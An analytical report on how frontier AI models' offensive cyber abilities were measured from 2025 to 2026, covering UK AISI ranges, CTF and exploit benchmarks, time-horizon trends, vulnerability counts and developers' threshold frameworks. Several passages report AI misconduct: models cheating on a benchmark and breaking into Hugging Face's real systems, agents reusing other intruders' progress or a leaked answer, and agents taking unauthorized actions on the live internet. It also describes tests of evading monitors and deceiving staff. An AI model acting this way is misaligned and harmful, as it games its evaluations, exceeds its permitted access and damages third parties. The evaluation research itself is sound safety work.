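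There is little direct evidence on novices using agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent to attempt challenges from a national competition. The student could try many strategies quickly, but a study of one person cannot establish the typical effect.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a larger comparison from a 72-hour online contest. About 73% of the 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 teams without them. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the other teams' overall but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%, and the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team. This fits the idea that agents help weaker hackers most. However, teams chose whether to use AI, and people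 who can set up an agent may be more skilled or committed than the average entrant.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that an inexperienced attacker used the two agents to break into 14 companies, despite making serious mistakes. The case supports RAND's conclusion that expertise is no longer essential. It does not support RAND's broader claim that the challenges are within reach of anyone who can install the software, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.

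### A step in what RAND measured

The two RAND studies do not show that the models' capability jumped suddenly. The trial measured how many people finished with a model's help, while the follow-up measured whether a model could finish by itself. Even if both had measured the same thing, a yes-or-no result at two dates could not show whether the underlying ability had grown steadily.

Much of the apparent jump probably comes from replacing the chatbot with an agent and removing the participant. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 could already solve many other hacking challenges as agents, so they would very likely have solved some of RAND's. Improvements in the models probably explain some of the jump too, particularly on the hardest chain, but measuring how much would require running the older models as agents on the same challenges.

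The shift from chatbots to agents was real and matters to defenders whatever its cause, but it began before RAND's trial ended. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* reports that Anthropic announced on November 13, 2025 that it had disrupted a Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude Code. RAND's participants were still using chatbots then. A reader of only the two RAND reports might date the arrival of capable hacking agents to the spring of 2026, but at least some attackers had been using them months earlier.

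### What a fair repeat would need

RAND could test this most cheaply, without participants, by running Opus 4.1 in Claude Code on the original chains with the same prompts and budget as Opus 4.6. If the older model also solved them, the newer models could not be the main explanation. Each model would need several runs because agents are inconsistent. In the tests by Dhakal and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 70 challenges in each of two rounds, but only 59 were the same in both.

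Each run would also need a fresh copy of the target. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind. They warn that real attackers could exploit systems that earlier intruders had already broken into, but the reuse also means that not every run in their test was an independent attempt. SC Media reports a similar problem in the Wiz study, where an agent found the answer in a misconfigured database and submitted it.

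To find out what novices can do, RAND would have to randomly assign them to work without AI, with an older or newer chatbot, or with an older or newer agent. Everyone would have eight hours and the same safeguards. Those with agents would install the software themselves, because RAND's conclusion depends on novices being able to do so.

Such a trial could be small if agents help as much as RAND believes. Detecting a rise from 30% to 48% with 80% power takes about 110 people per group, but by the same approximation, a rise from 5% to 80% takes fewer than ten, so 20 would be ample.

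The original chains would no longer be enough, because the newer agent has already saturated them. Harder challenges exist. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* that Claude Code solved only 19 of 30 web challenges. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding human defenders who can detect and stop an attack. This would make the tests more realistic but also more expensive, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill. Harder targets without defenders may soon be saturated too. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest cyber range UK AISI has built.

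## AI models complete cyber ranges, late 2025 to 2026

RAND gave people up to eight hours to complete its attack chains. By early 2026, UK AISI was testing agents on simulated networks that it estimated would take an expert about 20 hours to complete. Models' scores on shorter hacking exercises rose steeply in the second half of 2025, but no model completed one of the simulated networks until April 2026.

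### Capture-the-flag scores after mid-2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that success on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Part of that rise may be due to specialization, because GPT-5 is a general model and OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for long coding tasks.

The same gain in ability also raises scores most in the middle of the scale. On the curve used earlier for easy and hard cyber tests, a gain of about 2.1 units of ability raises a score from 27% to 76%, but another gain of the same size would raise it only to 96%. A rise of 49 points in three months is still large, but a later model could improve on 76% by at most 24 points on the same tasks.

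Models had more room to improve on UK AISI's hardest CTFs. The institute first reported a 73% success rate for Claude Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, but the model's score was lower in a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 published a few weeks later. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

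Mythos Preview's two scores, 73% and 68.6%, probably come from different tasks or separate runs. The 68.6% covers expert-level tasks in what UK AISI calls its advanced suite, which may not be the set behind the 73%. Chance could also explain the gap. All four scores in the later comparison match fractions of 105, which would fit 21 tasks with five attempts each. If so, 68.6% is 72 successes, and 73% on the same tasks would be 77. Two runs of the same test could easily differ by five successes, and GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview would be only three.

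### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

A CTF tests one skill at a time, so UK AISI also built two cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company's network, which The Decoder describes as about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts inside the network without login details. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and take data from a protected database. UK AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours.

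"Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

A run on "The Last Ones" can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many as UK AISI allows on its easier CTFs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that reuses some of the institute's data, describes a simple agent with standard hacking tools that can keep going for that long because its earlier work is condensed as the record grows. The paper also groups the range's 32 steps into nine milestones to give credit for partial progress.

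| Reported in 2026 | Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | no |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | no |
| About the end of April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | no |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | no |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

UK AISI also counted steps. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32, and the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed 22. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview finished in its ten attempts, which leaves an average of about 18 for the other seven. Most of its lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came from the runs that reached the end. (The comparison is slightly unfair to Mythos Preview, since it sets aside that model's best runs and keeps those of Opus 4.6.)

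On a chain this long, a small improvement in an agent's success rate per step greatly raises its completion rate. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, an agent with a 96.3% chance of passing each step would complete 30% of runs, and one with a 98.4% chance would complete 60%.

The steps in "The Last Ones" are unlikely to be equally hard. If they were, a model that completed 30% of its runs would average about 12 steps in the runs it failed. Mythos Preview averaged about 18, which suggests that the harder steps come later.

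Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. For 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. UK AISI's May post does not explain why GPT-5.5 went from two completed runs to three, but one extra success means little. The results do not establish whether GPT-5.5 or the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview was better at this cyber range.

The results may also understate what both models could do. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had at most 10 million tokens, so part of the gap between these older models and the 2026 models comes from the difference in budget.

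### One model, two checkpoints

The best results in the table came from a newer checkpoint of a model Anthropic had already announced. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases".

The rise from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 is weak evidence by itself that the newer checkpoint is better. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The "Cooling Tower" results strengthen the case, because the newer checkpoint completed that range three times and the earlier one never did.

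Those three successes are weaker evidence of skill at attacking industrial equipment than they might seem. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of "Cooling Tower", before it reached the industrial controls, so the newer one may have succeeded because it was better at conventional hacking.

Comparisons of models over time depend on which checkpoint is used. A chart that places Mythos Preview at its April announcement could show it completing "The Last Ones" either 30% or 60% of the time. UK AISI measured the higher rate only in a later version, so using it would overstate what the April model had been shown to do.

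### What the ranges left out

Both ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network. Neither has human defenders or the security software that many companies use, and agents face no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

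With defenders, a failed attempt could cost an agent more than time and tokens. Suppose that each try at a step succeeds with probability s and triggers an alert with probability d, and that the first alert ends the attack. The chance of passing the step before that happens is:

s(1 − d) / [1 − (1 − s)(1 − d)]

If each try has a 20% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of triggering an alert that ends the attack, an agent that keeps trying passes a step 79% of the time and completes a chain of ten steps about 10% of the time. With the same alert rate, an agent that succeeds on half of its tries would complete the chain 37% of the time. Without defenders or a limit on tries, both agents would finish every run. An undefended range can therefore make both agents look more dangerous than they are and hide a difference between them that would matter in a real attack. Real defenders miss some alerts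 and react slowly to others, so they would stop fewer attacks than this example implies.

David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Yet he said testers were still "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

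### CyScenarioBench

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, has added some of the missing defences to its own scenarios. Its *CyScenarioBench* describes simulated networks with monitoring tools that react to an attacker, and simulated employees whom the agent may have to deceive. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents but builds each network from scratch and keeps it private, so a model cannot succeed by remembering a published solution.

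Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, succeeded in an average of 59% of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, averaged 27%. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

These results come closest to a test on a defended network, but Irregular does not report how often the monitoring tools detected or stopped an agent. On Irregular's shorter challenges, GPT-6 Astra had a higher average score than GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated network attacks (100% vs. 94%) and on finding and exploiting weaknesses (100% vs. 85%), but about the same score on evasion (52% vs. 51%). This suggests that Astra is better at breaking in but not at staying hidden, though the evidence is weak because there were only 22 challenges across all three areas.

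### Real software and ExploitBench

Irregular also tested both models on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use current commercial and open-source products. The products had no planted weaknesses, so some challenges required the models to discover a flaw that the product's makers did not know about.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
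| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% (34 solved) | 38% (86 solved) |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Excluding the elite level, GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on the easy challenges. Irregular evidently predicted poorly which challenges would be difficult for these models, but the overall increase from 34 to 86 does not depend on those predictions.

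Irregular saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model used previously unreported flaws to break through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The experts' involvement may explain some of the difference, and so may the choice of targets, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI's finding contributed to its decision to place the model at the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework.

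In OpenAI's own testing, GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's previous model scored 78.5%, according to Alex Goryachev's website.

A perfect score means the benchmark is saturated, and OpenAI was also concerned that the model's training data could have included information about the flaws. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this version and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*.

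The score may have dropped from 100% to 39% because the newer flaws are harder to exploit, though the post by noze treats the gap as a measure of how little the perfect score meant. Running a model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public could test this. That model could not have memorized any of the flaws, so a similar drop in its score would point to difficulty instead of memorization.

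OpenAI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the new flaws, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded much more often while writing far less text. The evidence of improvement therefore does not depend on the saturated version of the benchmark. However, there are only 20 new flaws, so each one accounts for 5 percentage points of the score.

### A harder range falls at the first attempt

After Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", UK AISI began building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in.

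The institute expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time it was used. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median time and cost of a successful run.

| Model | Completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
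| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short. The five hours in the headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that comparing the time to build a test with the time to pass it doesn't compare human attackers with AI ones.

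Both Astra models completed every run, so only time and cost still distinguish them. GPT-6.2 Astra took 64% less time and cost 61% less than the other model. Both measures can keep improving after every run succeeds, but they also depend on how fast OpenAI's computers run the model and on OpenAI's prices.

UK AISI also reported that the models got in by forming hypotheses about the network, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behavior in its ranges before. The change may be partly due to the range, since an agent has less reason to experiment when someone has left a known weakness for it to find.

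The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, to GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, may be smaller than the title of NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) suggests. Gains on each step compound over a long chain. In a 32-step chain, an agent that improves from 90% to 99.5% on each step goes from completing 3% of its runs to completing 85%. UK AISI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Irregular's scores for the same two models on CyScenarioBench, 27% and 59%, show a large but less extreme improvement.

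### How well defended was Zero Energy?

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no team watching the network and responding to attacks. The results therefore do not show whether either model could avoid detection or keep its access once detected. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a security team plenty of time to act.

A mistake in the set-up also helped the models. They had no login details, but they could reach more of the internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended, much like an attacker who already has a foothold. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the models move through a hardened network than of how well they break into one. In the next version, UK AISI plans to run separate tests from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

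Other differences from a real company are harder to weigh. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer possible ways in but also less to search. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download tools.

UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, and warns that the results do not reflect how the models behave with safeguards on. Safeguards offer less protection when people can download a model and remove them. In a summary of separate tests from mid-2026, AISI reports that the leading downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, downloadable models could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

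So far, the only Zero Energy results are for OpenAI's models. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on two other ranges in July, but AISI's *Incident Report* on those tests covers agents' unauthorized actions on the live internet and gives no completion rates. As of late November, AISI had not announced range results for Mythos 5, Mythos 5.2 or Gemini 4 on its blog. AISI plans to test other developers' models on Zero Energy, which would allow the first direct comparison with the two Astra models.

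## Did cyber capability break from its trend in 2026?

AISI wrote that its Zero Energy results "highlight a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". Range completions are poor evidence of whether that advance broke from the earlier trend, because each run either succeeds or fails and a long chain of steps magnifies small gains in capability. AISI's time horizons and an index from Epoch AI each put many models on a single scale. Both place Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, above the trend of earlier models, but neither shows precisely how far above.

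### How AISI estimates a time horizon

AISI bases its time horizons on its capture-the-flag tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It runs each model with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and measures how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual way to do this, which is to fit a logistic curve. If t is the length of a task:

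success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log₂t − a))

Here a reflects the model's ability and b is how sharply success falls each time the length doubles. Setting the success rate to 80% gives the horizon:

log₂(horizon) = (a − ln 4) / b

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, AISI's estimate was 16 minutes. To find the trend, AISI takes the most capable model at each date and fits an exponential curve through their horizons. With a doubling time of D months, the horizon after m months is:

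starting horizon × 2^(m/D)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that D was 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The revised estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, so no single model is responsible for it.

The change from 8 to 4.7 months may partly reflect the choice of starting date. AISI does not state which period the November figure covers. In a separate study, Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In June 2025, Peters (2025) estimated about 5 months, using five benchmarks and a 50% success rate.

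Software tasks show a similar pattern. METR (2026) puts the long-run doubling time for time horizons at about 7 months. From METR's results, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for the period since late 2024, or 4.0 months if Mythos Preview is included. By early 2026, several estimates put the recent doubling time at about four to six months.

### What the trend predicted for April 2026

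Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about 6.3 months after it released Sonnet 4.5. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the predicted horizon is:

16 × 2^(6.3/4.7) ≈ 40 minutes

The range of 4.1 to 5.0 months predicts 38 to 46 minutes, and the older estimate of 8 months predicts 28 minutes. Yet Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within the 2.5-million-token cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, solved five of the six on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

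Taken at face value, a horizon of eight hours would be 12 times the prediction. To get there from 16 minutes in 6.3 months, the horizon would have had to double every 1.3 months. AISI reports that both models "significantly outperformed" the trend, but it does not conclude that the horizon grew this fast. It says it is unclear whether the models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

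### Why six long tasks cannot measure the gap

A perfect score on six tasks does not establish 80% reliability. A model that can solve 80% of such tasks would solve all six in a random set about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Repeated attempts show that a model is consistent on these six tasks, but not how it would do on others of the same length. AISI also has few human timings for the six, so some may take people less time than their labels indicate.

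The test is even less informative about how high the horizon might be. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so if a model handles 12-hour tasks easily, there are no harder ones for it to fail, and the horizon can't be located from a drop in the curve. Suppose one model has an 80% horizon of 16 hours, another has one of 160 hours, and success falls fairly gradually as tasks get longer. On six ten-hour tasks, the weaker model would get a perfect score about half the time and the stronger one 98% of the time, so a single perfect score would barely distinguish between them.

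AISI's later *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) suggests a much smaller lead than the eight-hour tasks do. It puts the leading models' horizon at roughly 2 hours with the same cap, and at 14 hours with a cap of 50 million tokens. The 2-hour horizon is possible despite perfect scores on eight-hour tasks because the curve is fitted to every task, so failures on shorter ones lower the horizon. The July method also includes a penalty that restrains extreme estimates when a model rarely fails.

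Two hours is three times the 40 minutes that the trend predicted. At 4.7 months per doubling, that would put the leading models about 7 months ahead of the trend. This estimate is rough because the two-hour horizon comes from the new method and the trend comes from the old one.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI reached a similar number in June 2026 by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit weaknesses. The benchmarks include AISI's CTFs and ranges, Cybench, and Irregular's CyScenarioBench. To build its indices, Epoch uses the same kind of curve as in the earlier example of easy and hard cyber tests, and estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. This lets Epoch compare models that took different tests. It also reduces saturation, because a harder benchmark can separate two models that both score near the maximum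 on an easier one.

Epoch then fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025 and converted each new model's distance from it into time:

months ahead = (model's score − trend's prediction) / trend's gain per month

Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The 7-month figure means that, at the earlier pace, models would have reached Mythos Preview's score about 7 months later. It does not imply that Mythos Preview took 7 months less to develop.

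These intervals allow a rough check for a trend break, which requires a gap of more than about twice its standard error. The lower half of Mythos Preview's interval implies a standard error of about 2.4 months, so its gap is 2.9 standard errors. GPT-5.5's gap is about 2.5 standard errors. Both pass, but not by much, given that the trend rests on little more than a year of models. Epoch does not state whether its intervals include the ordinary scatter of models around the trend line. If they don't, both ratios are too high.

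The underlying scores are also uneven. Epoch had to read some of them off published charts. Some benchmarks count a single attempt, while others count the best of 8 or 16. ExploitGym asks models to exploit 898 real flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60–70% of them could lead to the required result, so Epoch treated 65% as the maximum score. Epoch's results changed little with any maximum of at least 50%.

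Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and a test on smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency). For the ranges, Epoch used the average share of steps completed instead of the share of runs finished, which avoids the magnifying effect of long chains. Epoch left out Mythos Preview's three completions of "Cooling Tower" because AISI had not published the average number of steps.

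The choice of checkpoint also matters. Epoch says the stronger checkpoint is the one Anthropic gave to selected organizations on April 7, so its place on the chart is correct even though AISI published its results in May. The earlier checkpoint performed very close to GPT-5.5. Anyone who compared the two models using that checkpoint, or benchmarks that both had nearly saturated, would reasonably have concluded that Mythos Preview was not exceptional.

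### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Anthropic claimed a leap in vulnerability discovery, which means finding weaknesses in software, and in exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. An attacker with no ready-made tools needs both skills, but a defender benefits from discovery alone.

Epoch's index mostly measures exploit development, where the evidence for a jump is good. Anthropic's own tests on real software also show a jump. Earlier models could rarely produce an attack that let them run code of their choice on the target, and Mythos Preview often could. The ability has since spread. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, had built working exploits for six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked from security patches that had not yet reached users.

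For vulnerability discovery, Epoch found no public benchmark that could still distinguish the best models. The closest substitute is a private Anthropic test in which models look for flaws in open-source software and then try to exploit them. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos 5. These figures suggest a moderate advantage over Opus 4.8, but they don't show whether Mythos Preview broke from the trend.

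### The surge in recorded vulnerabilities

The most striking evidence on discovery comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a shared public catalogue where software makers and researchers publish newly found flaws. Epoch AI counted the flaws of high or critical severity from 21 major organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch later counted about 1,550 such flaws in June and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Mythos Preview was about 490.

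All the organizations that report to the catalogue together published an average of 1,634 high or critical flaws a month in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | High and critical flaws | Compared with the 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| February | 1,905 | +17% |
| March | 2,926 | +79% |
| April | 2,561 | +57% |
| May | 3,247 | +99% |
| July | 5,421 | +232% |
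| September | 7,748 | +374% |
| October | 8,492 | +420% |
| November | 7,995 | +389% |

This wider count rose sharply in March, before the announcement, and then fell slightly in April. Early use of Mythos Preview may have contributed to the March figure. The catalogue records when flaws are published, not when they are found, so the totals are of little use for dating a sudden improvement in discovery, which would appear as a gradual rise over several months.

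They also depend on how hard people look:

flaws found = effort × flaws found per unit of effort

If effort had risen to 3.6 times its 2025 level by May, the count would have risen by about 260% even if the models had not improved. Effort would actually have to rise by more than that, because the easiest flaws are found first. Effort certainly rose. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives organizations access to Mythos models to secure their software, offered up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI began a similar program, Daybreak, in May. Glasswing grew from roughly 50 organizations to more than 200 by July, according to the security company Brinqa. In August, OpenAI expanded Daybreak and gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refused fewer requests (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

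Nobody has published monthly figures for this spending, so it is impossible to tell how much of the surge came from more effort and how much from better models. The two causes are also not fully separate, since companies may have spent more because the new models made searching worthwhile.

Some evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small downloadable models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. However, recognizing a flaw in code that a tester has already picked out is easier than finding it in a large program. AISLE's result shows that the knowledge was not new, but not that a small model could have found the same flaws on its own.

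The other case is curl, a widely used library for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on the code before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Because Mythos Preview searched the same code after the earlier tools, curl offers a more direct comparison than the CVE totals. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so there may have been few flaws left for even a much better model to find.

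Some Glasswing participants were more impressed. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks estimated that AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but its estimate covered OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Neither company is neutral, since Anthropic gave participants free credits.

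Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. The ability to build exploits helps with both, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. This could save security teams a lot of time even if a given search does not find many more flaws.

### A jump, a larger model or exaggeration

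The case for a real jump is strongest for exploit development. AISI's tasks and Epoch's index both show a jump, but they are not independent because the index includes AISI's results. Some measures of general capability rose at the same time. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on a general capability index after two months, when a gain of that size had previously taken about six.

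The same analysis shows how hard it is to estimate a new growth rate from a jump. Growth is 1.86 times as fast as before if the faster period begins with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it begins with Opus 4.6, two and a half months later. The later start leaves so few models that Mythos Preview almost determines the slope by itself.

Mythos Preview's lead could also come from its size, though this is difficult to check because developers do not publish the sizes of their leading models. If companies spent 2025 releasing fairly small models that were cheap to run, and Anthropic then released a much larger one, it would land above a trend based on the small models even if the relationship between size and capability had not changed. Network defenders would still face a more capable model, but the jump would be a poor guide to future growth. Later models would stay a few months ahead of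 the old trend line, whereas under a faster trend they would rise further above it over time.

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks and its release had not led to a catastrophe. The match is largely due to the weaker checkpoint and saturated tests. The lack of a catastrophe is better evidence about how attackers behave than about what models can do. In September 2026, *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) reported no increase in attacks that use previously unknown flaws, and Brinqa found the same in its data through August. Sanabria thinks this is because criminals still do well with years-old flaws and have no reason to develop attacks on new ones until the old ones stop working.

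An accident in July is harder for the sceptics to explain. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark. According to Epoch, the two models chained together at least three previously unknown flaws. This happened on real systems, although the unreleased model may have done the hardest parts.

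The sceptics have a stronger case about discovery. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in both skills, but the public evidence supports a leap only in the other skill, not in discovery.

### The models of autumn 2026

AISI had not published a newer doubling time on its blog as of late October 2026, and Epoch's June analysis includes no models newer than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The best available substitute is CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of simulated attacks, because Epoch confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers were comparable.

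| Model | Release | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 59% |

Irregular called GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol a sharp increase. But Sol scored slightly below Mythos Preview, which was three months older, so part of Astra's gain was OpenAI catching up with Anthropic. Mythos 5 is the fairer comparison. If scores had kept rising at the pace between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, on the same kind of curve as Epoch's, they would have reached about 49% by September. Astra scored 10 points higher, equivalent to one scenario in a set of ten. That difference is compatible with either some further acceleration or steady growth since April.

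Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index of general capability in November, higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Epoch AI puts that trend at 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending it from o3's score of 147 in April 2025 gives about 169, so Fable 5.2 was about 5 points, or a little over four months, ahead. A similar estimate puts Mythos Preview about four months ahead in April 2026. A constant lead fits a one-time jump better than a faster trend, but both estimates are rough and neither is specific to cyber tasks.

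A firmer answer would require AISI or Epoch to add the autumn models to their series, and AISI would need longer tasks to do so. METR's software tasks are also too short, and it considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured with them. To measure longer horizons, testers would have to prepare enough long tasks that the best models fail some, and pay experts to spend days on each.

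## Yes-or-no threshold decisions, 2023–2026

Developers have to decide which safeguards a model needs before each release, without waiting for longer test tasks or firmer trends. Since 2023 they have done this largely by asking whether the model has reached a defined level of dangerous capability, which is a yes-or-no question even when the capability has grown gradually.

### From many test results to one verdict

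Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its own the following May. All three companies take roughly the same approach. They describe how a model could contribute to severe harm, define the capability that would make this possible, test models for it, and plan stronger safeguards for models that have it.

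Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every model within its scope takes automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not reached that level, or ask for deeper study, such as expert red-teaming or a wet-lab trial. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations.

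The verdict reflects both the test scores and a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how reliable each test is, with no formula for combining the scores. A mechanical rule could often give the wrong verdict. Suppose a harmless model has a 10% chance of exceeding the cut-off on each of five independent tests. If one high score is enough for a yes, the model gets a false yes 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If all five scores must be high, false alarms almost disappear, but a dangerous model with an 80% chance on each test gets a false no 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Judgement can avoid both extremes, but outsiders cannot recompute the verdict from the published scores.

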